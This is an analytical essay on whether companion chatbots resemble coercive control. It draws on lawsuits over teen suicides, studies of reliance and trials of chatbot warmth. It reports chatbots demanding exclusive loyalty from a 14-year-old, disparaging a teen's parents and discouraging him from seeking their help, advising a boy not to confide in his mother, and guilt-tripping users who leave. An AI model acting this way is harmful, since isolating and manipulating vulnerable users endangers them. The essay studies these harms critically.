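Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after using Character.AI for ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind it, Character Technologies. *Order* (2025), in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the case proceed, reproduces several of his chats. The judge took Garcia's allegations as true only for that ruling.

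The best-known of these chats is with a character imitating Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in *Game of Thrones*. The character asked Sewell to "stay loyal to me" and not to "entertain the romantic or sexual interests of other women". He was role-playing under invented names and had just said that he would do anything for her. The request is possessive, and for a boy of 14 "other women" presumably meant the girls at his school. But in the chats that the judge reproduces, no character disparages his parents or tells him to keep secrets from them.

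Sewell did withdraw from people. His parents noticed that he was spending more time alone in his bedroom, and he left the junior varsity basketball team. In a journal entry he wrote that he couldn't go a day without the character. The chatbot seems mostly to have taken up time he would have spent with others. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a case summary by his parents' lawyers, similarly attributes his social isolation to a compulsion to use the product. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) went further, telling a Senate subcommittee that companies make chatbots possessive in a way that "drives a wedge" between children and real relationships. Sewell's published chats support that claim less than the Raine chats do.

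That may be because so little of the record is public. Garcia testified that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets. The families suing the company say it is keeping the rest from them. In the other dispute, OpenAI says the Raines quoted too little. In both, outsiders have had to judge a long relationship from excerpts chosen by one side.

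The plainest example of chatbots disparaging a user's family comes from a Texas case. In December 2024 two parents sued Character Technologies under their initials, on behalf of their children. A.F. and A.R.'s *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) describes how A.F.'s autistic son, J.F., began using the app at 15 without his parents' knowledge. When he remarked that his parents "tend to be overprotective to a degree", a character replied that they were "way too protective and won't let you grow up". Other characters called them useless or said that they didn't deserve to have children. When J.F. planned to show his parents that he had been hurting himself, so that they could help, a character told him that they didn't "sound like the type of people to care", and he wrote back, "You're right."

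His mother also found chats in which the app cited Bible passages to argue that Christians are sexist and hypocritical. J.F. stopped going to his church's youth activities, which he had enjoyed. According to the complaint, the app caused this, but many 17-year-olds lose their faith without using such an app.

Many of these conversations began with J.F. complaining about his parents. Teenagers do this with their friends all the time, and the friends usually agree. But a friend has often met the parents, and sometimes gets bored of the subject or takes the parents' side. J.F. also heard much the same thing from several characters. These must have looked like independent opinions, even though they all came from one company's product and he had not asked another person.

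Some of the Texas evidence weakens the claim that the chatbots isolated J.F. One character made him promise not to hurt himself again and suggested calling a hotline. He was already being home-schooled when he downloaded the app, although his mother says he thrived on home-schooling until the summer of 2023. That autumn he asked to go back to public school, and his parents refused because his behaviour had become so aggressive that they feared for the other students. His request suggests that he didn't want to avoid everyone, though he may have wanted to get away from his parents, whom the characters kept criticising.

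More families have since made similar allegations. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) lists seven suits filed against OpenAI in California on one day in November 2025. According to California Insider's *Suicides and Delusions*, Zane Shamblin died by suicide at 23 and Amaurie Lacey at 17, and their relatives say that ChatGPT had first cut each of them off from his family.

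These allegations would be evidence of a pattern across users if the courts find them true. For now, the number of cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same two organisations, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, filed all seven and also brought the Garcia and Texas suits. Lawyers who have learned to look for isolation will find it more often and describe it in the same words. The Raines used a different firm, so their complaint is more independent evidence.

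### Companions that doubt parents, and companions that don't

The isolating remarks in Chen and Hiniker's interviews are milder, and the interviews involve no deaths or damages claims. When one participant's parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion on the app BIMOBIMO suggested that they might not understand how precious that kind of experience was to her. He promised to stay by her side and to "create memories that belonged only to us". He may have been right about her parents, but the remark is isolating because he paired a doubt about them with an offer to take their place. Another participant liked telling her companion about problems with her boyfriend because the companion always told her that she was right and her boyfriend was wrong.

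Chen and Hiniker report that exchanges like the one about the concert made participants more likely to rely on the companion. They suggest that this may keep some people from looking for support elsewhere, but they did not measure whether it did. The woman with the jealous Character.AI companion is a counterexample, since she went to see her boyfriend anyway.

Other companions encouraged contact with people. A 21-year-old who had worried about dying alone told her Replika she would like to go out and talk to people instead. It replied, "You should talk to people," and added that until then "you always have me". She eventually decided she no longer needed its support. When another participant left for school, his ChatGPT partner told him to enjoy his day and report back in the evening.

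The Replika's answer would be hard to classify. It encourages her to turn to other people but also reminds her that she doesn't strictly need them. The companion had first seemed to her like a person and not a tool in an earlier exchange, when she feared ending up alone and it replied, "you have me". Her Replika probably did her more good than harm, since it supported her plan and left her free to carry it out.

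Companies also say they want users to have other people in their lives. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation*, a statement on the Raine case, OpenAI (2025) says it keeps improving ChatGPT's training to "guide people toward real-world support". OpenAI was writing as a litigant, and the chats of 27 March show that the training could fail badly at the worst moment. Character.AI's published rules bar grooming and sexual harassment, but McGlynn and colleagues found no public document that governs what the model itself may do in an abusive role-play. The jealous queen could therefore be consistent with every rule the company had published.

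Many of these users were already lonely or at odds with their families, so it is difficult to say what the chatbot caused. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, an autistic man, feels that his family doesn't understand him. His companion claims to have had a family who hated that he was autistic. The story is invented, but the man says it helps his mental health and is worth the $40 he pays. If his family really doesn't understand him, a companion that agrees has taken nothing from him. Adam Raine, by contrast, still had people to tell and had begun trying to tell them. A reply that puts someone off a confidant can do more harm if he has only one or two, so earlier loneliness can increase the harm while making it harder to prove.

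Neither the lawsuits nor the 16 interviews can show how often companions make isolating remarks. Families sue when something has gone terribly wrong, and the Harvard audit recorded only answers to a goodbye. To estimate a rate, researchers would need conversations drawn at random from a provider's logs. In those where the user mentions a relative or friend, they would count the replies that encourage contact and those that discourage it. They would also need long histories, because a test of only the first few messages could miss isolating remarks. ChatGPT began by helping Adam with geometry and, after six months of conversation, advised him not to confide in his mother.

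## Intermittent reward

In an abusive relationship, intermittent reward is occasional, unpredictable kindness that gives the victim a reason to stay. A boyfriend might buy flowers just often enough to seem like the man his girlfriend first met. If he has driven away her sister, his kindness matters more because she has few other people left to be kind to her. The interrogators Biderman studied used occasional indulgences in much the same way.

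### Why unreliable rewards are hard to give up

Behaviour that was rewarded only some of the time tends to last longer after the rewards stop than behaviour that was rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect, "extinction" meaning the fading of a behaviour that is no longer rewarded. *Affective–associative two-process theory*, a paper on how to model the effect, traces research on it to the 1940s and describes the usual experiment. Subjects are first rewarded for a certain response, either always or occasionally. The rewards then stop or shrink, and the experimenter measures how long each group keeps responding.

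Suppose two women text men they are fond of. One has always received affectionate answers, while the other has received them at random, about one time in four. Then both men turn cold for good. The first woman notices at the first cold answer, because she has never had one before. The second is used to them. Even if nothing had changed, she would have a 5.6% chance (0.75 to the tenth power) of getting ten in a row, so ten could just be a bad run and she keeps trying. The chance of 20 in a row is 0.3%. Some researchers explain this persistence in a similar way, arguing that people give up according to how many expected rewards have failed to arrive. After ten cold answers, the first woman has missed ten expected rewards and the second only two and a half.

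*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on behavioural therapy for autism, summarises two other explanations that rely less on arithmetic. Frustration theory holds that subjects learn to keep responding even when they expect disappointment. Sequential theory holds that they learn that a run of failures comes before a reward. The paper also notes that constant reward teaches a behaviour faster, but the behaviour fades quickly when the reward ends. Rewards that come after an unpredictable number of attempts, as on a slot machine, produce more frequent and more persistent responding.

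The effect of intermittent reward is well known, but the evidence for it in people is limited. Researchers have tested it mainly in animals, according to *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD*. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* cites a judgement that the evidence is sparse even for gambling, the textbook example.

### Attachment to an abuser

The psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter applied the principle to domestic abuse in 1981. In their theory of traumatic bonding, a victim grows more attached to an abuser when he has much more power than she does and alternates abuse with kind or neutral treatment.

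*Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships* (Dutton and Painter, 1993) examined whether intermittent abuse and shifts in power predict women's attachment to abusive partners they have left. The researchers interviewed 75 women who had recently left such partners, 50 of whom had experienced physical violence. Questionnaires measured the physical and psychological abuse, how intermittent it had been and how power had shifted within the couple. The researchers also measured the women's attachment to the former partner, self-esteem and trauma symptoms, then repeated these measurements six months later. By then attachment had fallen by only about 27%. The total amount of abuse, its intermittency and differences in power together accounted for 55% of the variation in attachment at six months. Intermittency and changes in power were among the strongest predictors.

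That is a high figure for a psychological study, but it depends on the women's own accounts of both the relationship and their feelings. A woman who still misses her partner may remember more good days between the bad ones. Because every woman in the sample had left an abuser, the study also could not compare intermittent abuse with steady kindness, which is the comparison that matters most for chatbots.

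Later studies have mostly examined what accompanies the bond, not whether intermittent abuse causes it. Christman's master's thesis, *Expanding the Theory of Traumatic Bonding as it Relates to Forgiveness* (2009), surveyed 121 women in emergency shelters. Those with an anxious, preoccupied attachment to the abuser were more likely to intend to return, and the traumatic bond statistically accounted for the link. In *Why women sometimes stay with abusers*, published in The Conversation, researchers describe their study of 345 Nigerian women, in which signs of bonding were more common among those with more empathy. They also treat the fact that all 345 were still with their partners as evidence of bonding, but women also stay because of money, children and fear. *Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding*, by Reid, Haskell and colleagues (2013), found no widely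 accepted theory of how abusers bind their victims and reported that the two scales designed to measure the bond still needed proper testing.

*The Invisible Abuser* (Lesiak and Gelsthorpe, 2025), a British study, tried to exclude other reasons for staying by interviewing 18 women who had their own money, often lived apart from the abuser and faced no threats when the relationship ended. In most cases the man had left, and the woman wanted him back. One woman could recall a hundred outstanding happy moments from her abusive relationship, but none from the 12 years she had spent in a marriage without abuse before it. Another spent hours wondering what she had done to make her partner "switch".

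Lesiak and Gelsthorpe conclude that a victim can form such a bond without being captive, and their sample supports this. If they are right, the theory applies more easily to chatbots, whose users can always close the app. They also conclude that intermittent reinforcement alone can create the bond, but their evidence cannot establish this. They recruited only women who had stayed because of love, all 18 of whom reported childhood adversity, and did not interview women who had received the same treatment and left.

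### What varies in a companion app

An app works by intermittent reward only if it rewards a user's actions some of the time but not always, and she cannot predict when. The most detailed inventory of features that might meet these conditions is in *Playing Games with My Heart*, by Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026). In November 2025 they recorded scripted walk-throughs of five popular apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They documented what a new user encounters but did not test how users respond.

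Linky's slot-machine mini-games and random card draws fit the definition exactly. Users spend in-app currency on the draws, and some cards are rarer than others. The company chose to build these features, but the prize is a card rather than affection, so they are ordinary gambling mechanics inside a companion app. The daily currency that Replika, Linky and Paradot give out is predictable, because it arrives the first time the user opens the app each day.

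The replies themselves are less predictable, and some are bad. Rauh and colleagues logged 25 cases of poor text or images, including a character that wrote the user's lines as well as its own. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier theory that varying replies are among the features that make chatbots addictive. The researchers analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own addictive use. The entries supported the theory's claims about agreeable replies and instant answers, but the researchers do not report the same for varying replies. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because people can respond to a pattern of reward without noticing it.

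A better objection is that if every reply is affectionate, the user is rewarded each time, however much the wording varies. Developers do choose to let replies vary, but the bad ones are probably not deliberate. Rauh and colleagues suspect they result from cost-saving.

Companies clearly plan unprompted messages. Linky sent the researchers dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot also give users in-app currency for switching notifications on. The user can't predict when the next message will come, but it comes whatever she does, so at most it rewards the habit of checking her phone. At dozens a day, the messages are also hardly scarce. The researchers could not tell from the walk-throughs whether irregular timing makes anyone check more often.

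Some apps sell intimacy or make users earn it. Linky, Paradot and Replika assign a level to the user's "relationship" with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". Paradot told one researcher that it was creating memories of their chats, then showed an offer to upgrade when the researcher tried to see them. This resembles a partner who gives affection in return for compliance, and the companies designed it to make money. But users who pay normally get what is behind the paywall, and the unpredictability comes from poor explanation. Paradot sometimes raised the level suddenly without saying why, and several apps were vague about what a subscription included. Rauh and colleagues did not measure whether any of these practices make people more attached.

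A companion on BIMOBIMO blocked a user after arguments. This comes closer to intermittent reward, because the user presumably couldn't tell how many messages she would have to send to win him back.

Characters that turn cold, jealous or insecure are the nearest match to the men in Dutton and Painter's study. Their affection becomes unpredictable, as it did with the gentleman in Chen and Hiniker's interviews who turned on his user. Responsibility for the design is mixed, since a fan wrote that character but Linky itself offers a "Yandere" category, which Rauh and colleagues associate with possessive, obsessive and violent relationships. Nobody has measured whether volatility keeps users for longer. It drove that user away, and other people may pick a volatile character for the same reason they pick a novel with a volatile hero.

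A software update can change a companion overnight. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about romance with AI, found complaints about inconsistent behaviour, including one about a Replika who "used to be lovely and creative". HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, a summary of De Freitas's 2026 paper, gives abrupt updates as an example of how a companion can become inconsistently responsive and the attachment dysfunctional. Users can't predict updates, but a single change for the worse isn't a pattern of intermittent reward. There is also no sign that companies time updates to create such a pattern.

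An update of this kind is more like the second phase of the learning experiment, when rewards stop. The theory predicts that users whose companion had always been warm will notice at once and soon give up. If some of them grieve for months instead, partial reinforcement does not explain their grief.

### Constant warmth

Most of the research describes companions that are warm nearly all the time. Shen and colleagues describe chatbots' "predictable and resolute positivity", and one Reddit user in their study got hooked on "getting complimented endlessly". Shen and colleagues call the main mechanism behind addictive use the "AI Genie", in which users can get exactly what they want with minimal effort, nearly the opposite of what a slot machine offers. The HBS AI Institute's summary also lists "steady affirmation" among the attractions of AI companions.

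Constant affirmation is also the simpler explanation for why users return. Partial reinforcement explains why people persist when they get nothing, but a user whose companion always responds warmly comes back because every visit is pleasant. The provider has little reason to end the affection, so nobody finds out how quickly she would stop returning without it.

If anything, this resembles love-bombing, the overwhelming affection that some abusers show at the start of a relationship. Many of the women Lesiak interviewed described it, according to the University of Cambridge's *Study shows how domestic abusers build ‘trauma bonds’ with victims*. Rauh and colleagues found that characters claimed a connection with the user very soon after the first messages, and that expressions of vulnerability and pining were common from the start in all five apps. The Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking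 hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025), an opinion piece, warns of technology that can "love-bomb at scale". For the women, though, the early affection was harmful because once the men turned cruel, the women tried to recover the partner they had first met. A user has no reason to do this if the companion stays affectionate.

Early affection doesn't reliably win people over either. In an experiment with American participants, *CompanionSim* (2026) found that people rated chatbots instructed to act as companions slightly less likable than others and had less cognitive trust in them (trust based on judgements of competence). Claims about a relationship with the user lowered every rating. The effect was clearest among women, while men and the younger half of the sample showed no significant difference. The participants were assessing chatbots for a study, and someone who downloads Linky in search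 of a girlfriend may well react differently.

Companion chatbots are also not especially habit-forming for people who did not seek one out. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some participants to a companion chatbot and others to word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey (22%) had used the chatbot again, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players (62%) who had played again. This difference can't be attributed to intermittent reward. Word games arguably reward people less reliably than a friendly chatbot does, since players fail to solve some puzzles, but the two activities also differ in many other ways.

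No published experiment seems to have varied a chatbot's reward schedule. Kirk and colleagues came closest, but they varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, not how predictable its warmth was. That difference affected whether people chose to say goodbye to the chatbot in the group that had talked to it for a month, but not after a single session. Sadness also rose faster among users of the warmer versions. Together, these results suggest that warmth can build attachment over time without deliberate unpredictability. The curiosity hook that De Freitas and colleagues tested offered an uncertain reward, but only once, at the end of a short chat.

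A direct test would give one group a steadily affectionate companion and another group a companion that was equally affectionate on average but unpredictably so. Researchers would then withdraw the affection from both groups and measure how long people kept writing. Before that, they could check whether affection varies in real products. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses transcripts of real conversations to infer the rules that best explain how companions respond to vulnerable users, and the same approach could show when companions are affectionate.

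Intermittent reward is the weakest of the four parallels with coercive control because companion chatbots usually reward their users constantly. Where the reward does vary, nobody has shown that the variation keeps people using them.

An earlier version of California's *SB 243*, a 2025 bill on companion chatbots, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". The Assembly later narrowed the bill, and the law the governor signed in October 2025 does not contain the clause. A chatbot that was always affectionate would have complied with the clause, but the draft also targeted chatbots that encouraged more use, which might have covered such a chatbot.

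## How dependency builds up

A man who takes over his girlfriend's bills makes it harder for her to leave, because she comes to depend on him for money. A user can similarly come to depend on a companion chatbot for comfort, advice and company, often so gradually that the user couldn't say when it happened.

Attachment is an emotional bond with the chatbot, which a user may notice mainly when she misses the chatbot. Reliance is a behaviour, which *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as the extent to which people turn to an AI for emotional support and for help managing their feelings. Attachment and reliance can both be harmless. Emotional overreliance is reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. A widow who tells a chatbot about her day every evening relies on it. She overrelies on it if she has stopped answering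 her daughter's calls, or won't see a doctor until the chatbot agrees.

Hours of use alone don't show whether someone is dependent on a chatbot. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, while people who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being. Someone who spends ten minutes a day asking a character what to do about her marriage may be doing worse than someone who spends three hours a night writing a fantasy serial with one.

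### From confiding to deferring

Most accounts of dependency follow the same sequence. The user confides something and gets a warm reply that fits her situation. The chatbot remembers what she said, the conversations become a daily routine, and she starts asking it to judge things as well as to listen. By then she is distressed when the chatbot is unavailable. Some of these steps are much better supported by evidence than others.

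People who chose a companion chatbot seem to confide in it more over time. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites interviews with Replika users whose trust and self-disclosure grew. But *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* describes an earlier experiment in which 118 people had to get acquainted with Mitsuku, an older chatbot. Over three weeks they confided in it less and less, and they never came to see it as a friend.

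Memory is thought to turn separate chats into a relationship. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* argues that it gives the user and the chatbot a shared history, so that a forgotten detail feels like a slight. When Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier chats, those participants noticed the memory and came to see the model as slightly more of a friend, but memory made no difference to how much they liked it or to their emotional and social health. Users could also mistake warmth for memory. Among participants whose model remembered nothing, the versions that sought a relationship seemed 13 points more personalised on a 100-point scale.

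Habitual use may contribute more to dependency than early confiding does. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys of Character.AI users, taken about a year apart. Those who used it most intensively at the first survey used it more for companionship and confided in it more at the second. People who had used it mainly for companionship at the first survey also went on to use it more intensively, but people who had confided more did not. All of them were already users at the first survey, so the study could have missed an earlier stage in which confiding came first. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped using Character.AI.

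Deference is easiest to see in individual conversations. One man in Nguyen and colleagues' study, unsure where he stood with a girl he liked, asked a character called Psychologist whether he should try to see her or carry on as he was. A woman told her chatbot that she would hold it responsible if she and her boyfriend broke up and things went badly. Friends give advice on such things too, but they can usually remember how the person's earlier relationships turned out.

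The last step, distress when the chatbot is unavailable, depends partly on the company that runs it. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, users described losing a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. A companion can also change while it stays online. One participant in Nguyen and colleagues' study complained to her chatbot that it no longer sent her gifts, flowers and poems.

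Distress at a companion app's shutdown is weak evidence of a disorder, since people also grieve for friends and dogs and nobody calls that overreliance. It is better evidence of the provider's power, because a user usually can't take her companion and its memories to a competitor. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* describes how model changes, outages, subscriptions and limits on memory can turn emotional attachment into technical and economic dependence. The comparison with a man who controls his partner's bank account is closest here, although a company can shut down an app because it has run out of money, without wishing to control anyone.

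### What 110 people wrote to their companions

Most studies of dependency rely on self-reports. Nguyen and colleagues instead read 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They excluded conversations that were entirely role-play, because what a user says in character may not reflect their own feelings. Three to five people read each conversation and checked every user message for 14 behaviours related to overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. A label counted only if most of the readers agreed on it.

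At least one reliance behaviour appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. The readers found an observable harm in 12 conversations (10.5%).

The 63.2% figure sounds alarming mainly because the list of behaviours is broad. Treating the chatbot as a genuine companion was the most widespread behaviour, appearing in 58 conversations. One user asked a character to talk about its "life as a spy". Users were most often labelled as sharing their private lives, which accounted for 608 of the 1,711 labels. Nguyen and colleagues say that disclosure and companionship are not inherently harmful.

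Behaviours closer to the definition of overreliance were much rarer:

| What the user did | Times | Conversations (of 114) |
|---|---|---|
| Sought comfort or support from the chatbot itself | 178 | 16 |
| Let it settle emotionally important questions | 87 | 13 |
| Claimed that it alone could meet their needs | 16 | 5 |
| Said they had no need to talk to other people | 5 | 5 |
| Returned to it compulsively | 1 | 1 |

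On these figures, perhaps one in seven conversations shows emotional dependence, and explicit rejection of human contact is rare. But transcripts probably understate both compulsion and withdrawal from other people, since a user who has stopped seeing her friends may never mention it.

A few people account for most of the behaviour. Five conversations contained 60.7% of all the coded messages, and the top two contained 43%. Long conversations have room for more messages of every kind, but an average across users would still describe hardly anyone in this group. A provider checking for overreliance would do better to look for the few users who show it constantly.

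The harm labels also need careful reading, because 37 of the 117 were negative emotions, some no worse than irritation at an unhelpful reply. Another 19 were "dependency". Emotional dependence is also listed as a reliance behaviour, so it is unsurprising that the two often occurred together. The readers recorded one case of a chatbot displacing human relationships and one divorce.

All 14 reliance behaviours are things the user does, whereas coercive control is about what the other party does. A user might say that only her chatbot understands her because it has told her so for months, or she might say it while the chatbot is urging her to ring a friend. One woman seems to have become dependent on a chatbot called Lexa even though it had encouraged her to seek support from people and to see a therapist, which she couldn't afford. She kept returning to Lexa for comfort and told it that she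 would always love it.

In most cases, the conversations also cannot show dependency building up over time. Only 63 participants had usable timestamps, and half of those had chat histories covering no more than about two and a half hours.

### Teenagers who worry about their own use

Nguyen and colleagues studied only adults. For teenagers, the broadest account is *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, by researchers at Drexel University. They narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities to 3,930, then sorted 17,053 quotations from those posts into 53 topics.

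The posts describe companion chatbots as a source of comfort and recognition, and as a place to explore an identity or rehearse a difficult conversation. They also describe attachment that had become a problem, chatbots replacing friends, and trouble at school. Much of what helped these users, such as being able to talk to a chatbot at two in the morning, also made it hard to stop.

The study doesn't show how many teenagers are in this position. The researchers searched for words associated with attachment, distress and overuse, then told a language model to favour passages about dependence when selecting quotations. They also used an automated step to identify posts probably written by teenagers, based on clues such as mentions of teachers and exams. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those it labelled as teenage matched the reference labels, but it missed about a quarter of the posts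 that should have qualified.

### What the trials found

The best-known trial of chatbot dependence came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Because the assignment was random, the groups should differ only in the format and topics they were given.

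By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less with other people, with a regression coefficient of −0.02 for each. Everyone used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier (0.03), less sociable (−0.05), more emotionally dependent (0.10) and more prone to problematic use (0.04). These are the trial's most quoted results, but they are not randomised, because participants chose how long to talk. The differences are also small. Emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a five-point scale after the first week, close to the minimum.

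The researchers randomly assigned people to type or to talk to one of two voices, and either to be given topics or to choose their own. At equal amounts of use, people who typed were more dependent than people who talked to either voice. But the voices also led people to talk for longer, so comparing people at equal amounts of use can distort the result. People given personal topics ended up lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent.

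Kirk and colleagues randomised how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, which is the behaviour that matters most here. Compared with the cooler versions, the warmer ones raised sadness at the end of conversations by about six points out of 100, reliance by nearly three and the wish for future AI companionship by nearly six. Meanwhile, the appeal of warmth faded. Participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth.

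In 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose over the month while enjoyment fell. The researchers interpret this as a split between "wanting" and "liking", which can also occur in addiction. The percentage alone is weak evidence, because when two ratings each rise or fall, there are only four possible combinations, and some people will show this one by chance. The difference between chatbot versions is more convincing. One extra person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warmer chatbot instead of a cooler one, and for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional matters.

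Kirk's participants relied on the chatbot almost nine points more when they discussed emotional topics than when they debated British policy. This seems to contradict the OpenAI and MIT result, but Fang compared personal topics with whatever people most wanted to talk about. Daily policy discussions seem unlikely to make people miss a chatbot, which may explain the difference.

Smaller trials also found attachment without much sign of dependence. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared Replika with word games for 21 days, and the 155 people who finished showed no overall difference in loneliness or social health. After a week, the Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale), but the gap closed by the end. The paper also describes a five-week study of 149 people. Participants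 encouraged to use chatbots socially grew more attached to them but no more dependent, and they came to like spending time with other people more.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a trial that compared 306 people who gave up AI for two weeks with a control group of 319. Loneliness fell further among those who gave it up (a coefficient of −0.099), and they socialised more. But participants had used AI for productivity and entertainment as well as for social interaction, so the result isn't specific to companionship. They may have socialised more simply because they asked colleagues things they would otherwise have asked a chatbot.

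### Comfort

The evidence that companions comfort people is at least as good as the evidence that they make people dependent. De Freitas, whose experiments on manipulative goodbyes reflected badly on the industry, is also an author of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). In one of its experiments, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person and better than watching YouTube. In another, people talked to a companion every day for a week. Their loneliness was on average more than seven points lower after a session than before it, a bigger drop than they had expected.

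A chatbot can improve people's mood without making them less lonely. In a trial at the University of British Columbia, 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Sam improved students' mood more than the journal did but had no more effect on loneliness. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the researchers suspect that people also need to give support, which a chatbot never requires. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that warmer chatbots lifted people's mood after a conversation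 but did not improve their emotional or social health four weeks later.

A new student has hundreds of potential friends within walking distance, and the researchers caution that someone more isolated might benefit more. A survey of older people in Guangzhou, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, is consistent with this. Those who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human connections. But among those users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between companion use and higher well-being was strongest among lonely people. Neither survey establishes whether the chatbot helped.

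Some benefits are too large for a loneliness scale to capture. The woman who missed her companion's flowers and poems also told it that it had helped to keep her alive. It had urged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. But she felt guilty about not making more time for it, so the relationship gave her both a reason to go on living and a sense of obligation to a piece of software. Anyone who wanted to relieve her of that obligation would have to be careful not to take away her reason to live.

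### Does the product cause it?

A provider accused of making people dependent can reply that dependent people choose its product. There is good evidence that lonely people do. In the 2025 Character.AI survey, people with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. Users interviewed by Aalto University researchers had often turned to a companion chatbot during loneliness, grief or the end of a relationship.

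Following people over time only slightly clarifies whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or the reverse. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots were lonelier afterwards. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but not the other way around. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and suspect the influence runs both ways.

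The follow-up of Character.AI users points in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues found that sustained use was associated with less time with other people, which in turn was associated with lower well-being. The indirect effects were tiny (about −0.02), and fewer than four in ten of the original participants took part again. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbot use replaced time with friends or people with fewer friends kept using chatbots.

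Researchers at Aalto University compared the Reddit posts of Replika users with those of other users over time. The Replika users wrote more about relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, according to the university's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. The university calls the work causal, which may be too strong a claim because people chose when to download Replika. A divorce, for example, could lead someone both to install the app and to write sadder posts.

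Trials avoid this problem but have the opposite one, because their participants didn't go looking for a companion. They were given one and typically talked to it for five or ten minutes a day over a few weeks. Their situation is different from that of someone who downloads a girlfriend chatbot after a break-up and talks to it until three in the morning. A trial that finds little dependence in ordinary volunteers is therefore weak evidence about the five people who produced most of the coded messages in Nguyen's study.

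Kirk's trial is still the best available evidence on whether a chatbot's design affects attachment, because it assigned people to warmer or less warm chatbots at random. Ordinary people became more attached to the warmer models, so design has some effect regardless of who the users are. The effect was greatest at moderate warmth and declined when the chatbot gushed. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that peak. Loneliness probably has a large influence on who seeks out a companion chatbot, but the chatbot's design probably also affects how attached they become.

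## How far the comparison with coercive control holds

Companion chatbots can make people more attached to them, and some plead with users or belittle their families. The human rights barrister Susie Alegre (2024) argues in *Against the Corporate Capture of Human Connection* that this resembles domestic abuse. She described the boom in companion AI as "more akin to corporate coercive control than a tech-enabled cure for loneliness". One of her examples is Sydney, an alter ego of the Bing chatbot, which told a married journalist that he loved it and not his wife. She suggests banning the sale of AI designed to replace human emotional relationships.

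Alegre's article is a short opinion piece and does not set out the argument in steps. It would have to run roughly like this:

1. Coercive control is a pattern of certain tactics that subordinates a person.
2. Companion chatbots use those tactics.
3. The tactics subordinate the people who use the chatbots.
4. So companion chatbots exercise coercive control over their users.

The definition is close to Stark's, but it depends less on the tactics than it seems to. Children use guilt on their parents, and new couples neglect their friends. Such behaviour is coercive control only when one person ends up living under another's rules.

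The claim about tactics is true of some chatbots, but Flourish did not pressure users to stay. There is good evidence of guilt trips and isolating remarks, but much less of intermittent reward.

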